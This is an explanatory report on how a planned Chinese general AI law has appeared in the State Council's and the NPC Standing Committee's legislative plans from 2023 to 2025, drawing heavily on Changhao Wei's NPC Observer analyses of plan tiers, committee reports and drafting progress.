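# Changhao Wei on China's planned AI law in the State Council's and legislature's plans, 2023–2026

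## Who Changhao Wei is and how China's legislative plans work

Since 2023, China's cabinet and national legislature have included a general law on artificial intelligence (AI) in their published lists of planned legislation, though the wording of the entry keeps changing. Most entries in these lists give only a bill's title. Depending on the list and the heading above it, a title can mean that a vote is due within months, or only that a ministry has started to look at the subject. Changhao Wei, who runs the English-language website NPC Observer, was explaining these lists to outsiders well before the AI law appeared in them, and his short comments on that law draw on that earlier work.

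The site is named after the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, whose almost 3,000 delegates meet once a year, in March. The rest of the time, its Standing Committee (NPCSC), with about 170 members, acts in its place. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, the NPCSC makes the vast majority of China's national laws. It usually meets near the end of each even-numbered month. The State Council, China's cabinet, drafts many of the bills the NPCSC considers. The Communist Party's leadership stands above both bodies, and the NPCSC has to seek its instructions on major issues in lawmaking.

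Wei holds a law degree from Harvard, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Changhao Wei*. *About NPC Observer Monthly* dates the founding of his site, NPC Observer, to October 2016 and its companion newsletter to June 2023. From 2021 he worked at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. In May 2026, he wrote in *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Wei, 2026) that his fellowship there would end in July and that he was working out his next steps. He does not appear to have announced a new position since. He planned to keep the site going for legislative sessions, public consultations and major news, but put the long analyses on hold. Wei writes as "we" on the main site and as "I" in the newsletter, where he allows himself to be more tentative.

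### How a bill becomes law

The official guide on the legislature's website, China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026), lists four stages, starting with the introduction of a bill. NPC Observer starts earlier, with planning and drafting, which are the stages that matter for a law that nobody has introduced yet.

Every project has a lead drafter, usually a State Council agency, one of the NPC's ten special committees (each with its own subject area) or the Legislative Affairs Commission, the NPCSC's professional staff of over 200. Drafting can take years. When an agency drafts, its text first goes to the Ministry of Justice, which reviews and revises it on the State Council's behalf and may shelve it or send it back. NPC Observer Monthly's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) describes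 this process for the State Council's own regulations and adds that the same procedures apply to agencies' draft laws where relevant. Once the State Council's leadership approves the text, the State Council can submit it to the NPCSC.

Agencies also fight over drafts. NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) gives the example of the 2014 amendment to the Budget Law. The Ministry of Finance, as lead drafter, deleted a provision that let the central bank manage the national treasury, which in effect moved that power to the ministry. Experts and legislators objected, and a later version restored the provision. Such disputes are one reason a bill can stay in planning documents for years without the public seeing a draft.

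After a bill is submitted, the Council of Chairpersons, the NPCSC's small leadership group, decides when it goes on the agenda. By default, the NPCSC reviews a bill at three separate sessions before voting. Two reviews are enough if members largely agree, and one is enough for a narrow change or an emergency. Between sessions, the Legislative Affairs Commission and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee collect comments, now normally from the public as well, and rewrite the draft. In the legislature's previous term (2018–2023), 51 bills that went through three reviews took an average of about ten months from first review to passage, typically six to fourteen.

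A bill that reaches review will almost certainly pass in the end. The NPCSC has voted down only one bill in its history, an amendment to the Highway Law, and has permanently shelved four others. But it can take a long time to pass a bill. A bill used to expire if two years went by without another review, but Wei (2024) points out in *March 2024* that since March 2023 the legislative leadership has been able to keep such a bill from expiring.

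### The NPCSC's five-year plan

The Legislative Affairs Commission drafts a plan for each five-year term, and the Party's central leadership must approve it. The current plan came out on 7 September 2023 and runs to 2028. It sorts projects into three categories in descending order of priority or readiness: 79 bills in Category I, 51 in Category II, and about a dozen broad subjects in Category III.

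Wei's site, NPC Observer, has described the plan's binding force in two slightly different ways. When the plan was released, NPC Observer (2023) called such plans non-binding guidelines. A follow-up analysis by the site placed them between binding authority and recommendation, closer to the former. The second description fits the record better, because the NPCSC does try to follow the plan. But Zhao Leji, who chairs the NPCSC, has said that the plan may be "dynamically adjusted according to actual needs", and that Category III subjects and unlisted projects can move into an annual plan when conditions are ripe. For example, the NPCSC passed the Private Economy Promotion Law in April 2025, although its title does not appear in the 2023 plan.

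The last paragraph of Category I allows for unlisted laws in several named areas, including national defence, foreign-related law and the healthy development of AI. NPC Observer interprets this to mean that a bill in one of these areas would have the same priority as any other Category I project, but that nobody has committed to producing one. The legislature passed a fair number of defence and security bills under similar language in the previous plan.

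The Antarctic Activities and Environmental Protection Law shows how the paragraph can work in practice. The NPCSC dropped the law's title from the 2023 plan. Wei (2024) reported in *January 2024* that the committee in charge of the draft then suggested it still fell under the paragraph's wording on foreign-related law. In 2026, the NPCSC scheduled it for review. But the bill had a large head start because the committee had finished a draft before the plan came out.

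### The NPCSC's annual plan

The Council of Chairpersons approves the annual plan twice. For example, it approved the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026. The gap leaves time for the full NPC's March session. By law, the Standing Committee must consider NPC delegates' proposals when it plans.

The annual plan first lists bills already before the NPCSC, often with the month of their next review, and then new bills due for a first review that year. An open clause for unlisted needs follows, much like the closing paragraph of the five-year plan. The backup projects come last. NPC Observer (2024) describes these as bills that will most likely become law eventually but have lower priority for now, and so are unlikely to come before the NPCSC that year. Some do move up, however. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature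 Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) cites the revision of the Counterespionage Law, which the NPCSC passed in April 2023.

Research items are easy to miss in the Chinese text of the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024) because they share one long paragraph with the backup projects. Under the instructions at the end of that paragraph, which apply to both, the parties concerned should press on with research and drafting, and the NPCSC will arrange review as circumstances allow. Wei's site lists the two separately because a backup project has a title, while a research item is only a subject, such as cyber governance.

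Even the dates in this plan are tentative. The NPCSC scheduled the Financial Stability Law for further review in June 2024, but the bill was on its list again in 2026.

### The State Council's annual plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes its own legislative plan each year. The Ministry of Justice drafts it from agencies' proposals, and the State Council's leadership approves it. Table.Media's *State Council* (2026) reports that the Party also approved the 2026 plan. According to Wei, these plans are not binding.

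The annex to the State Council's 2023 plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), has a numbered list of 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit to the NPCSC that year, with the agency responsible for drafting each one. Below it, a single run-on sentence lists 34 more bills that the State Council was "preparing to submit", without numbers or drafting agencies. A final heading covers anything else the Party or the State Council might assign.

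Which of the two lists a bill is on is a weak predictor of how soon it will advance. The Social Assistance Law was one of the 17, and the NPCSC's March 2024 work report still listed it among the year's legislation. Wei warned that a few bills in that report might end up as backup projects, and the finished plan made the Social Assistance Law one of them. By 2026 it was due for review again. In 2023 the State Council was only "preparing to submit" amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law, but the NPCSC first reviewed them in April 2024. The Law on National Development Plans, also listed as "preparing to submit" in 2023, did not pass until 2026. "Preparing to submit" has therefore meant a wait of anywhere from under a year to three years or more.

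In June 2025 the Ministry of Justice proposed stricter rules for listing regulations in this plan. An agency would first have to submit a draft, and the parties concerned could not have major disagreements about it. The ministry proposed these as new conditions, which suggests that in earlier years a regulation could be listed without a finished draft.

The State Council's and the NPCSC's annual plans need not match. The State Council's 2026 plan omitted the Trademark Law, and National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) put the omission in its headline. Wei pointed out that the bill was in the NPCSC's plan for the same year. Someone who reads only one of the plans can wrongly conclude that a bill has been dropped.

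The table below lists every tier and its meaning. The meanings for the two NPCSC plans follow NPC Observer's translations and comments, while those for the State Council's plan are plain translations of the official labels.

| Plan | Tier and Chinese label | Meaning | What an entry does and does not promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPCSC five-year plan | Category I (第一类项目) | Conditions are relatively ripe; submission planned within the term | A named bill, a responsible body and an intention to submit by 2028. No promise of review or passage |
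| NPCSC five-year plan | Closing paragraph of Category I (适时安排审议) | Unlisted laws in named areas, for review "at the appropriate time" | Category I priority if a bill arrives. No promise that one will |
| NPCSC five-year plan | Category II (第二类项目) | Work without delay; submit when conditions become ripe | Drafting work. No promise of submission this term |
| NPCSC five-year plan | Category III (第三类项目) | Conditions incomplete; more research and debate needed | Study of a subject. No bill and no date |
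| NPCSC annual plan | Continued review (继续审议) | A bill already before the NPCSC | Another review, often with a month. No promise of a vote |
| NPCSC annual plan | Initial review (初次审议) | A new bill | A first review that year. No month, and no promise of passage |
| NPCSC annual plan | Open clause (适时安排审议) | Room for unlisted laws in named areas | Permission to add bills during the year. Nothing specific |
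| NPCSC annual plan | Backup project (预备审议项目) | Likely to become law eventually; lower priority now | Continued preparation. Review that year is unlikely |
| NPCSC annual plan | Research item (研究……立法项目) | A subject to study for possible legislation | Research, perhaps drafting. No named bill |
| State Council annual plan | To be submitted (拟提请) | A bill the cabinet intends to send to the NPCSC | A drafting agency and a target year. The cabinet may miss it |
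| State Council annual plan | Preparing to submit (预备提请) | A bill in preparation | Some work by an agency. No submission scheduled that year |
| State Council annual plan | Other assigned projects (交办的其他立法项目) | Whatever the Party or the State Council assigns | Room for additions. Nothing specific |

### How many planned bills reach review

According to Wei's site, NPC Observer, the legislature completed on average about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects in its five-year plans over the previous two terms, plus a handful from Category III or from outside the plans. "Completed" here means that the legislature reviewed the bill, whether or not it passed. NPC Observer's forecast for the current term was similar.

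At those rates, the legislature would review about 59 of the 79 Category I bills in the current plan and 13 of the 51 in Category II before its term ends in March 2028. That would leave about 58 of the 130 named bills unreviewed.

The 75% figure overstates the chances of a Category I bill that has not yet been submitted to the NPCSC. When the plan came out, 8 of the 79 bills had already passed and another 14 were before the NPCSC. If those 22 all count toward the total, the legislature needs to pass only 37 of the remaining 57, about 65%, to reach 59.

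Even fewer projects become law. The previous plan had 116 projects in its top two categories. The legislature reviewed 66 of them, but 15 bills were still pending when the term ended. If all 15 came from the plan, about 51 of the 116 projects, or 44%, had become law. But most projects that miss one term return in the next. Of the 50 that the last legislature never reviewed, the NPCSC dropped only seven outright from the new plan, and several of those might survive in another form, according to NPC Observer.

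None of these rates covers the closing paragraph. It has no list of titles, so there is nothing to divide by.

### Delegate bills and the committee reports

The plans come out once a year and contain very little information about how far drafting has progressed. To find that out, Wei uses the reports that NPC special committees write on delegate bills.

A delegation or a group of at least 30 delegates can introduce a bill at the March session. Nearly all such bills propose legislation. Delegates can also submit "suggestions", which need only one signature and mostly go to government agencies. Delegate bills are not public, and according to limited official data, only about half have contained a draft text. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) found that the legislature had not acted directly on a delegate's legislative bill in four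 decades. The session's presiding body instead sends the bills to the special committees. Over the next four to six months, the committees consult the relevant ministries and Party bodies and talk to the sponsors, then report to the NPCSC in October and December.

Delegates introduced an average of 465 bills a year from 2013 to 2022, but only 269 in 2025 and 226 in 2026, the lowest number in at least two decades. In *May 2025*, Wei (2025) attributes the decline to stricter vetting before submission, which seems to discourage proposals that do not match the priorities of the agencies concerned. If he is right, a delegate bill on a subject is now also weak evidence that officials do not object to the subject being raised.

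Wei sorts the committees' answers into five classes, by how close a proposal is to becoming law:

1. The legislature passed the law later that year.
2. The NPCSC is still reviewing the bill.
3. The project is already in an NPCSC legislative plan.
4. The project is in no plan, but the committee thinks it should be.
5. The committee considers the law premature or inadvisable.

For projects already in a plan, the committee usually discloses how far the drafters have got, which may be the only public information on their progress. Wei finds the last two classes the most interesting because they show what might enter the pipeline and what will stay out. From the reports for 2023 he picked out, among others, a bill for an AI law, a proposed Plant Protection Law that the agriculture committee wanted in a future plan, and an animal-abuse law that was politely refused. He has since made the round-up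 a yearly feature.

The committees often say that a project may enter a plan "when the conditions are ripe", without giving a date. In 2021, a delegate bill on protecting black soil led the agriculture committee to draft a law and submit it within the same year. In 2002, a committee acknowledged that the household registration rules from the 1950s needed replacing, but the project did not appear by name in a five-year plan until 2023, when it was placed in Category II.

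## 2023: the AI law enters two plans

### The State Council's plan of June 2023

On 6 June 2023 the State Council published its legislative plan for the year, which included an AI law. The entry is just seven characters, 人工智能法草案 ("draft artificial intelligence law"). It comes 25th of 34 bills, between a Radio and Television Law and a Pharmacists Law, in the sentence that begins 预备提请全国人大常委会审议 ("preparing to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation"). The plan's annex gives no drafting agency, date or description of the contents.

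The plan uses the word "draft" for all 34 bills in the sentence, including some that nobody had written yet, so the word does not show that a text of the AI law existed. In an English notice about the plan, the State Council (2023) counted only the 17 bills due for submission that year as draft laws for the NPCSC to deliberate, which excluded the AI law.

Much of the press made stronger claims. According to Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), a draft would go to the NPCSC that year. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers "within this year" and counted more than 50 measures up for review. Feng probably made this mistake by merging the two lists, since the 17 bills for submission and the 34 in preparation add up to 51. TechNode's *China includes AI law in this year's legislative work plan*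 (2023) also reported that the draft would go to the NPCSC, but with no specific timeline. The most careful report was Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), which described the State Council as "preparing" a draft and called the timeline unclear.

There were reasons to expect a law fairly soon, though they weren't evidence of how far the drafting had got. ChatGPT had made AI regulation urgent in many countries, and China's internet regulator had proposed rules for generative AI that April. Li Zonghui, who works on AI law at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, told Global Times that the idea went back to 2017, when the State Council's AI development plan called for an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethics.

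Wei does not appear to have commented on the entry at the time. The summary line for his June 2023 newsletter, NPC Observer (2023), mentions new laws on foreign relations and accessible environments, but neither the State Council's plan nor AI. Going by the heading alone, the entry meant that the State Council was working on an AI law or considering one, but had not scheduled a submission for 2023.

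The legislature's annual plan, released eight days earlier, fits that interpretation. NPC Observer counts 35 projects for review and 25 backup projects in the plan, and does not name an AI law among them. The plan's open clause for urgent additions mentions cybersecurity but not AI. Seven of the ten new laws among the backup projects were also on the State Council's "preparing to submit" list, including the Telecommunications Law and the Pharmacists Law. So the two bodies often agreed on which bills were in preparation, but the NPCSC did not yet include the AI law.

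### How far the drafters had got by the end of 2023

Better evidence came in December, in the NPC education and science committee's required response to a bill calling for an AI law. Fang Lan and 29 other delegates from Shaanxi province had introduced the bill at the March session. The response is in a collection of committee reports that opens with the National People's Congress' *全国人民代表大会监察和司法委员会关于第十四届全国人民代表大会第一次会议主席团交付审议的代表提出的议案审议结果的报告* (2023). The committee confirmed that the AI law was in the State Council's plan and reported that government agencies had organised research and preliminary studies, with discussions of privacy and of who should be liable when AI causes harm. It did not mention a draft.

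Other bills on the same "preparing to submit" list were much further along, as the committees' reports disclosed:

| Bill | Progress by late 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Accounting Law (amendment) | The Ministry of Finance had sent a draft to the State Council in August 2021; the Ministry of Justice was reviewing it |
| Teachers Law (revision) | The Ministry of Education had sent a draft to the State Council in October 2022; the two ministries were revising it |
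| National Parks Law | The State Council had a draft; the Ministry of Justice was collecting comments and revising it |
| Telecommunications Law | The industry ministry had a draft and was still coordinating with other agencies |
| Pharmacists Law | The National Health Commission had a draft and had asked for comments on it in 2017, 2020 and 2021 |
| Prisons Law (revision) | The Ministry of Justice had started work and was studying the main problems |
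| AI law | Agencies were doing research and preliminary studies |

The AI law was therefore among the least advanced bills in a tier that already carried little commitment. The forecasts that a draft would go before lawmakers in 2023 were wrong, and the heading, properly understood, gave no reason to make them.

### The five-year plan of September 2023

The NPCSC released its five-year plan on 7 September 2023, three months after the State Council's plan. None of the 130 titles in the NPCSC's plan is an AI law. The closest are an update of the Cybersecurity Law in Category I and a Digital Economy Promotion Law in Category II.

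The AI law's absence from the bills listed in the five-year plan looks like more than an oversight. Of the 51 bills in the State Council's 2023 plan, 50 have a counterpart in the five-year plan that NPC Observer translated, counting a couple that changed names and a few that the NPCSC attached to a related bill. The AI law is the only one without a title there. Its early stage cannot fully explain this, because the Prisons Law revision was at a similar stage and went into Category I. The planners gave no reason, but they may not have decided whether AI needed a single general law, or they may have doubted that one could be ready by 2028.

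AI appears instead in the closing paragraph of Category I, which provides for legislation that the Party leadership's decisions require in six areas. One of these is legislation to "advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The NPCSC is to schedule such legislation "at the appropriate time", and the paragraph names no one to draft it.

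The paragraph does not specifically call for an AI law, either. It covers amendments, repeals, legal interpretations and standalone decisions as well as new laws, so the NPCSC could satisfy it by adding a few articles on AI to an existing law, without passing a general AI law.

Wei's site treated the new position as a promotion. In the previous five-year plan, AI had been in Category III, among the subjects that needed more research before anyone could propose a bill. The site identified five subjects that had moved up from there. Four became titled bills: the Territorial Spatial Planning Law in Category I, and laws on industry associations, social credit and the rights of overseas Chinese in Category II. The fifth, AI, moved up to Category I without a title.

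In the same analysis, Wei cautioned that the paragraph meant only that the legislature would prioritise an AI law like any other Category I project, not that it would "definitively consider" one. Wei did not give a date or estimate the likelihood.

The education and science committee's response in December is a partial test of this reading, with mixed results. The committee put the AI law in its second group of proposals, for projects it wanted in an annual plan once conditions were ripe. The first group was for projects already in the five-year plan or the NPCSC's 2023 plan. So the committee did not count a mention in the closing paragraph as a listing, which makes "like any other Category I project" seem slightly overstated.

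But one detail of the wording supports Wei. In the National People's Congress collection, the committee hopes to see nine of the second group's ten projects included in a five-year or annual plan. For the tenth, the AI law, it mentions only an annual plan. This is most likely because the closing paragraph already covered an AI law for the five-year period, so the next step was to include it in an annual plan. The committee did not say so, and the difference may just be loose drafting.

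### What the closing paragraph has produced

The main precedent is the defence and security laws that the previous legislature passed. NPC Observer attributes them to a similar paragraph in the old plan, but does not list them or estimate how many would have passed without it. These laws show that the NPCSC uses such a paragraph, but they are a poor guide to how it would treat a new civilian subject that involves many agencies.

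The NPCSC had dropped a planned law on military-civil fusion, a strategy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian industry that the United States had taken measures to contain. One of Wei's guesses was that the project continued under the paragraph's wording on defence, "just less visibly so". If he was right, officials may leave out the title of a law they still want in order to draw less attention to it. He did not suggest this about AI, and it would be a strange explanation there because the State Council had published the AI law's title three months earlier.

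The Antarctic law is still the clearest case. The previous five-year plan and the NPCSC's 2019 annual plan both listed it by title, and the NPC's environment committee reported a finished draft in October 2022. The new plan left the title out eleven months later.

Wei doubted that the legislature had abandoned a bill so close to review. In September 2023 he suggested, only as a "maybe", that it would become part of the planned environmental code, a single statute that would combine many environmental laws. (His English list mistakenly has "Arctic" where the Chinese title beside it has "Antarctic".)

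About six weeks after the plan came out, the environment committee pointed to a different route in its reply to a bill from Yang Xiaotian and 30 other delegates, which asked the legislature to speed up the Antarctic law. The committee noted that the new five-year plan provided for improving the system of foreign-related laws (完善涉外法律体系) and promised to submit its draft in due course. The same Chinese phrase appears in the closing paragraph. The committee did not say outright that the paragraph covered its bill, and Wei wrote only that it "intimates" as much.

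On 6 November 2026 the NPCSC adopted the Antarctic law as a separate statute, as it had promised, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Wei had correctly said that the project was still active, but was wrong about the code. At the same session, the NPCSC ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which shows that it can act on AI without passing a domestic AI law.

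The Antarctic case shows that a bill with no title in the five-year plan can still become a separate law within the same term, and that a committee can use the wording of the closing paragraph to continue work on it. The missing title in September 2023 did not mean that the Antarctic law had been abandoned, and the same inference about the AI law would have been just as unsafe.

It is much weaker evidence that an AI law will pass. One reason is that people notice this case because it succeeded. There is no published list of the bills that officials hoped to bring in under the closing paragraph, so nobody can count the failures or calculate a success rate.

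The Antarctic bill was also much further along than the AI bill at the end of 2023. The environment committee had written the Antarctic draft and could submit it to the NPCSC without waiting for a ministry. The education and science committee had no AI draft. It promised to study the main issues and urge State Council agencies to move faster, and a committee can do little more when another body is drafting the law. Those agencies also had more to agree on. Even the interim rules on generative AI, released in July 2023, had to be issued jointly by seven departments.

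The Antarctic law took about four years to get from a finished draft to adoption, while the AI law, as far as the committee disclosed, was still in preliminary studies.

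## 2024 to early 2025: a second listing and a framework draft

### Two plans a day apart

The NPCSC released its annual plan for 2024 on 8 May, and the State Council released its own the next day (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). Only the State Council's plan named an AI law. Wininger (2024), in *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, counted 21 bills that the State Council meant to submit to the NPCSC that year, up from 17 in 2023. The AI law was instead among the bills that the State Council was only "preparing to submit", as in 2023, along with a revision of the Trademark Law.

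The NPCSC's plan had 39 projects for review and 23 backup projects, and none of them was an AI law. AI appears once, in a short list of research subjects after the last backup project. NPC Observer translates the four subjects as a comprehensive law on finance; the fiscal and tax system; cyber governance; and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". Unlike the finance item, the AI item doesn't specify a form of legislation, so an amendment or several narrow statutes would satisfy it as well as a general AI law would.

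The two plans are compatible because the State Council's plan lists what the cabinet's agencies are working on, while the NPCSC's is mainly a calendar of what legislators expect to review. The State Council had not promised to submit the AI law in 2024, so the NPCSC had no review of it to schedule. The Trademark Law revision, which was in the same tier of the State Council's plan, was absent from the NPCSC's 2024 plan but was on the NPCSC's list by 2026.

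The State Council's 2023 list of 34 bills in preparation allows a broader comparison. In its 2024 plan, the NPCSC scheduled at least six of those bills for a first review, including the Accounting Law amendment and the Prisons Law revision. It made at least 15 others backup projects, a few of them under new names. At least 11 had no title anywhere in the plan, including the Pharmacists Law and the Radio and Television Law. The AI law did slightly better than those 11, because the NPCSC at least named its subject. (The Consumption Tax Law may be in a similar position, since the fiscal and tax system was another research subject.)

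Some readers again took the State Council's entry for a promise. The law firm Akin Gump told clients in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that, under the 2024 plan, the State Council would submit the draft to the NPCSC that year. The plan does not support this. The notice is dated 16 April, more than three weeks before the plan came out, so the firm either updated it later or was working from the 2023 plan, which does not support the statement either.

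### What a legislative official wanted from an AI law

On 11 July 2024 Wang Hongyu, a senior member of the legislature's staff, explained how he thought China should legislate on AI. He did not propose starting with a general law. Wang headed the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission and was speaking at the China Internet Rule of Law Conference in Beijing, an annual meeting of officials, scholars and technology companies. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, recorded and summarised the speech.

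Wang discussed the problems that AI raises for intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics, but he thought people should not exaggerate them. He argued that too much concern with safety could hold the technology back and cause China to lose its competitive position, and wrote that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展就是最大的不安全). He cited Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which required a person to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle, as a law that hurt an industry. He also compared the American and European approaches at length and argued that China should follow neither blindly.

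His proposals went roughly from the lightest tool to the heaviest:

1. Use existing law first, and have the legislature or the courts interpret it where necessary. His example was whether developers may use copyrighted works to train large models.
2. For particular uses of AI, authorise local governments or the State Council to make rules, as China had done for intelligent connected vehicles.
3. Where an urgent problem is holding the industry back, pass a "small, fast, and nimble" statute or amend an existing law.

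Wang wanted general AI legislation to cover only basic issues common to the whole field, because risk categories, qualification requirements and liability rules should differ from one use to another. It would also have to fit with the existing laws on personal information, cybersecurity and data security. He suggested considering changes to the criminal law for serious abuses of AI.

Under this approach, a general AI law would have a fairly limited role and no particular deadline. The approach also fits the open wording of the NPCSC's plan from two months earlier. If the legislature's staff expected to handle the pressing problems through interpretation and narrow amendments, they had little reason to reserve a place for a comprehensive bill.

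The speech's value as evidence depends on whom Wang was speaking for. According to Geopolitechs, he needed the Commission's approval to speak, so he was in effect giving its position. That is a plausible inference, but an outsider's. The newsletter also described the Commission as the body responsible for drafting the AI law, which doesn't match what an NPC committee disclosed later that year. The speech is therefore good evidence of how the legislature's staff might judge an AI bill, but weaker evidence of what the drafters were putting in it.

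The newsletter Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact the law for at least two to three years. Neither Wang nor Wei made that prediction. The forecast has held so far, since the law had not passed by December 2026.

### The framework draft

The next news of the drafting came from the annual reports on delegate bills. In January 2024, Wei had summarised the education and science committee's answer to the first AI bill of the new term, whose lead sponsor was Fang Lan. Just before the March 2025 session, Changhao Wei (2025) summarised the committee's answer to a second AI bill in *February 2025*. Its lead sponsor was a different delegate, Fang Yan.

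| | Committee's report for 2023 | Committee's report for 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the delegates wanted | Protection of human rights, rules on AI ethics, a regulatory framework, international cooperation | Rules on developing and applying AI, especially to protect state secrets and prevent AI-driven espionage |
| Who was working on the law | "Relevant State Council agencies" | The Ministry of Science and Technology, as lead drafter |
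| Progress | Preliminary research, including on privacy and on liability for harm | A "framework draft" |
| Place in the NPCSC's plans | To enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe" | The subject was already in the five-year plan and the 2024 plan |
| What the committee promised | To study the main issues and press the agencies to move faster | To continue its own research, follow AI's development and press the drafters to move faster |

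One phrase in Wei's January 2024 summary makes the project sound slightly more advanced than it was. He wrote that the committee would urge agencies to "accelerate the drafting process". The committee's text in the National People's Congress collection refers to speeding up the AI "legislative process" (立法进程), which can begin well before drafting. Wei reported the rest of the passage accurately.

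The framework draft was real progress. A year after the committee could report only preliminary studies, one ministry was in charge and had written something. It was also useful to learn which ministry, since the State Council's 2023 plan had not named one. The internet regulator had been the first-named issuer of the 2023 interim rules on generative AI. Without a public text, there is no way to check whether the choice of a science ministry for the law reflects a preference for promoting AI over controlling it, especially since a lead drafter has to negotiate with other agencies.

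Wei put "framework draft" in quotation marks and did not explain it. The phrase probably means an outline of the law's structure and main rules, without a full set of provisions. The public drafts are academic proposals, not the government's draft. They include the 2023 Model Law, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) calls an "unofficial scholars' draft", and the draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*.

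Among the projects in Wei's round-up, the AI law, which had a framework draft, was clearly ahead of a proposed Chips Law and behind a Climate Change Response Law. The environment ministry had completed a draft of the climate law, although the five-year plan included that subject only for research. The finance and economy committee had been working on the Digital Economy Promotion Law with 18 other agencies since May 2024. Drafting of a Defence Industry Law had started in 2015, and nine years later the committee was still asking the departments to hurry. The main economic planning agency doubted that anyone had shown a need for the Chips Law, and the committee agreed.

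The ministry still had to turn its framework into a full draft and send it to the State Council, where the Ministry of Justice would review it. That review alone can take years. The NPCSC first reviewed the Accounting Law amendment more than two and a half years after the State Council received it. The culture ministry submitted a draft Culture Industry Promotion Law in 2019, but the Ministry of Justice was still revising it in late 2023, and the NPCSC left it out of the 2024 plan. The law on public health emergencies moved faster. The National Health Commission sent its draft to the State Council in May 2023, and the NPCSC scheduled the bill for a first review in 2024.

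Wei reported the committee's disclosures about the AI law without making a prediction or inferring a timetable from the framework draft. In the same newsletter, he did predict that an amendment to the domestic violence law would not come "any time soon" and that a Chips Law would not be on the agenda soon.

### Backup project or research item?

Wei's February 2025 newsletter also differs from his earlier posts on the AI law's place in the plans. In it, he relays the committee's account that legislation on the "healthy development of AI" was a research project in the five-year plan and a backup project in the 2024 plan. He had previously written on his site that it was in the closing paragraph of Category I in the five-year plan and among the research items in the 2024 plan. He did not comment on the difference.

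Both labels can be traced to the Chinese text of the 2024 plan published by the National People's Congress. The AI clause comes under the heading 预备审议项目 ("backup projects"), where the NPCSC lists ten laws to enact (制定), twelve to amend (修改), and then subjects to study (研究), which include AI. NPC Observer's count of 23 backup projects matches the ten laws to enact, the twelve to amend, and a related amendment given in brackets in one of the first ten entries, so it doesn't include AI.

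"Backup project" correctly describes the heading, but "research item" fits the AI entry better. The difference matters because Wei's site describes backup projects as likely to become law eventually. That is reasonable for the Teachers Law revision, which already had a full draft. But the NPCSC had called only for research on AI legislation and had not said it wanted a general AI law.

The state of drafting is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Several of the 2024 backup projects, unlike the AI law, already had drafts by late 2023. But a finished draft was not required. The law on public interest litigation by prosecutors also became a backup project, although the country's top prosecutors' office was still writing a first proposal for it in October 2023.

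The label "research project" is harder to defend for the five-year plan. Category III is for subjects that need more research, and Wei seems to use "research project" to mean that category, since he applies it to climate legislation and labour standards while calling other projects "Category II". AI was in Category III only in the previous plan. The closing paragraph of the current plan provides for review (适时安排审议) rather than research, so Wei's original description is correct. The committee may have been using "research" loosely, or someone may have been thinking of the old plan.

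In its December 2023 report, the committee did not count the closing paragraph as a listing, but in its report a year later it treated the subject as part of both plans. The new annual plan explains why the committee counted the subject in that plan, but not why it now counted it in the five-year plan, whose text had not changed. The committee probably had no fixed rule for counting a subject without a title.

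"Research project" understates the AI law's place in the five-year plan, and "backup project" overstates its place in the 2024 plan. The Chinese texts do not show that the NPCSC promoted the law from a research project to a backup project within about eight months, though someone who relied only on the February 2025 newsletter could conclude that it had.

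## 2025 and 2026: from a named draft law to “comprehensive legislation”

### The title disappears

On 8 March 2025 the NPCSC submitted its annual work report to the full NPC. China Daily reported that the NPCSC planned to review 34 bills that year and, separately, to "intensify research" on legislation in emerging sectors, listing AI first, followed by big data, autonomous driving and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). *March 2025* (Wei, 2025) reproduced the sentence on emerging sectors but commented only on other parts of the report.

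Within weeks, Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee and dean of Tsinghua University's law school, explained why research was enough for now. According to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), he told a forum in Beijing that the legislature accepted the need to regulate AI but saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law. He was also reluctant to borrow from the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Zhou's view matters more than most because his committee revises bills between reviews and would have to work on any AI bill. His view also agrees with what Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission said in July 2024.

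Both annual plans came out in mid-May. The NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC) scheduled 37 bills for review, none of them an AI law. In its *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), the "healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展) again comes at the end of the backup section, now with two other subjects. The only change is that the 2025 plan drops the verb 研究 ("study"), which the 2024 plan had put before these subjects. AI was still a research item in substance, although the change could look like a small promotion. The 2024 plan already contained the instruction to press on with research and drafting, and the 2025 plan still gave no title for an AI law.

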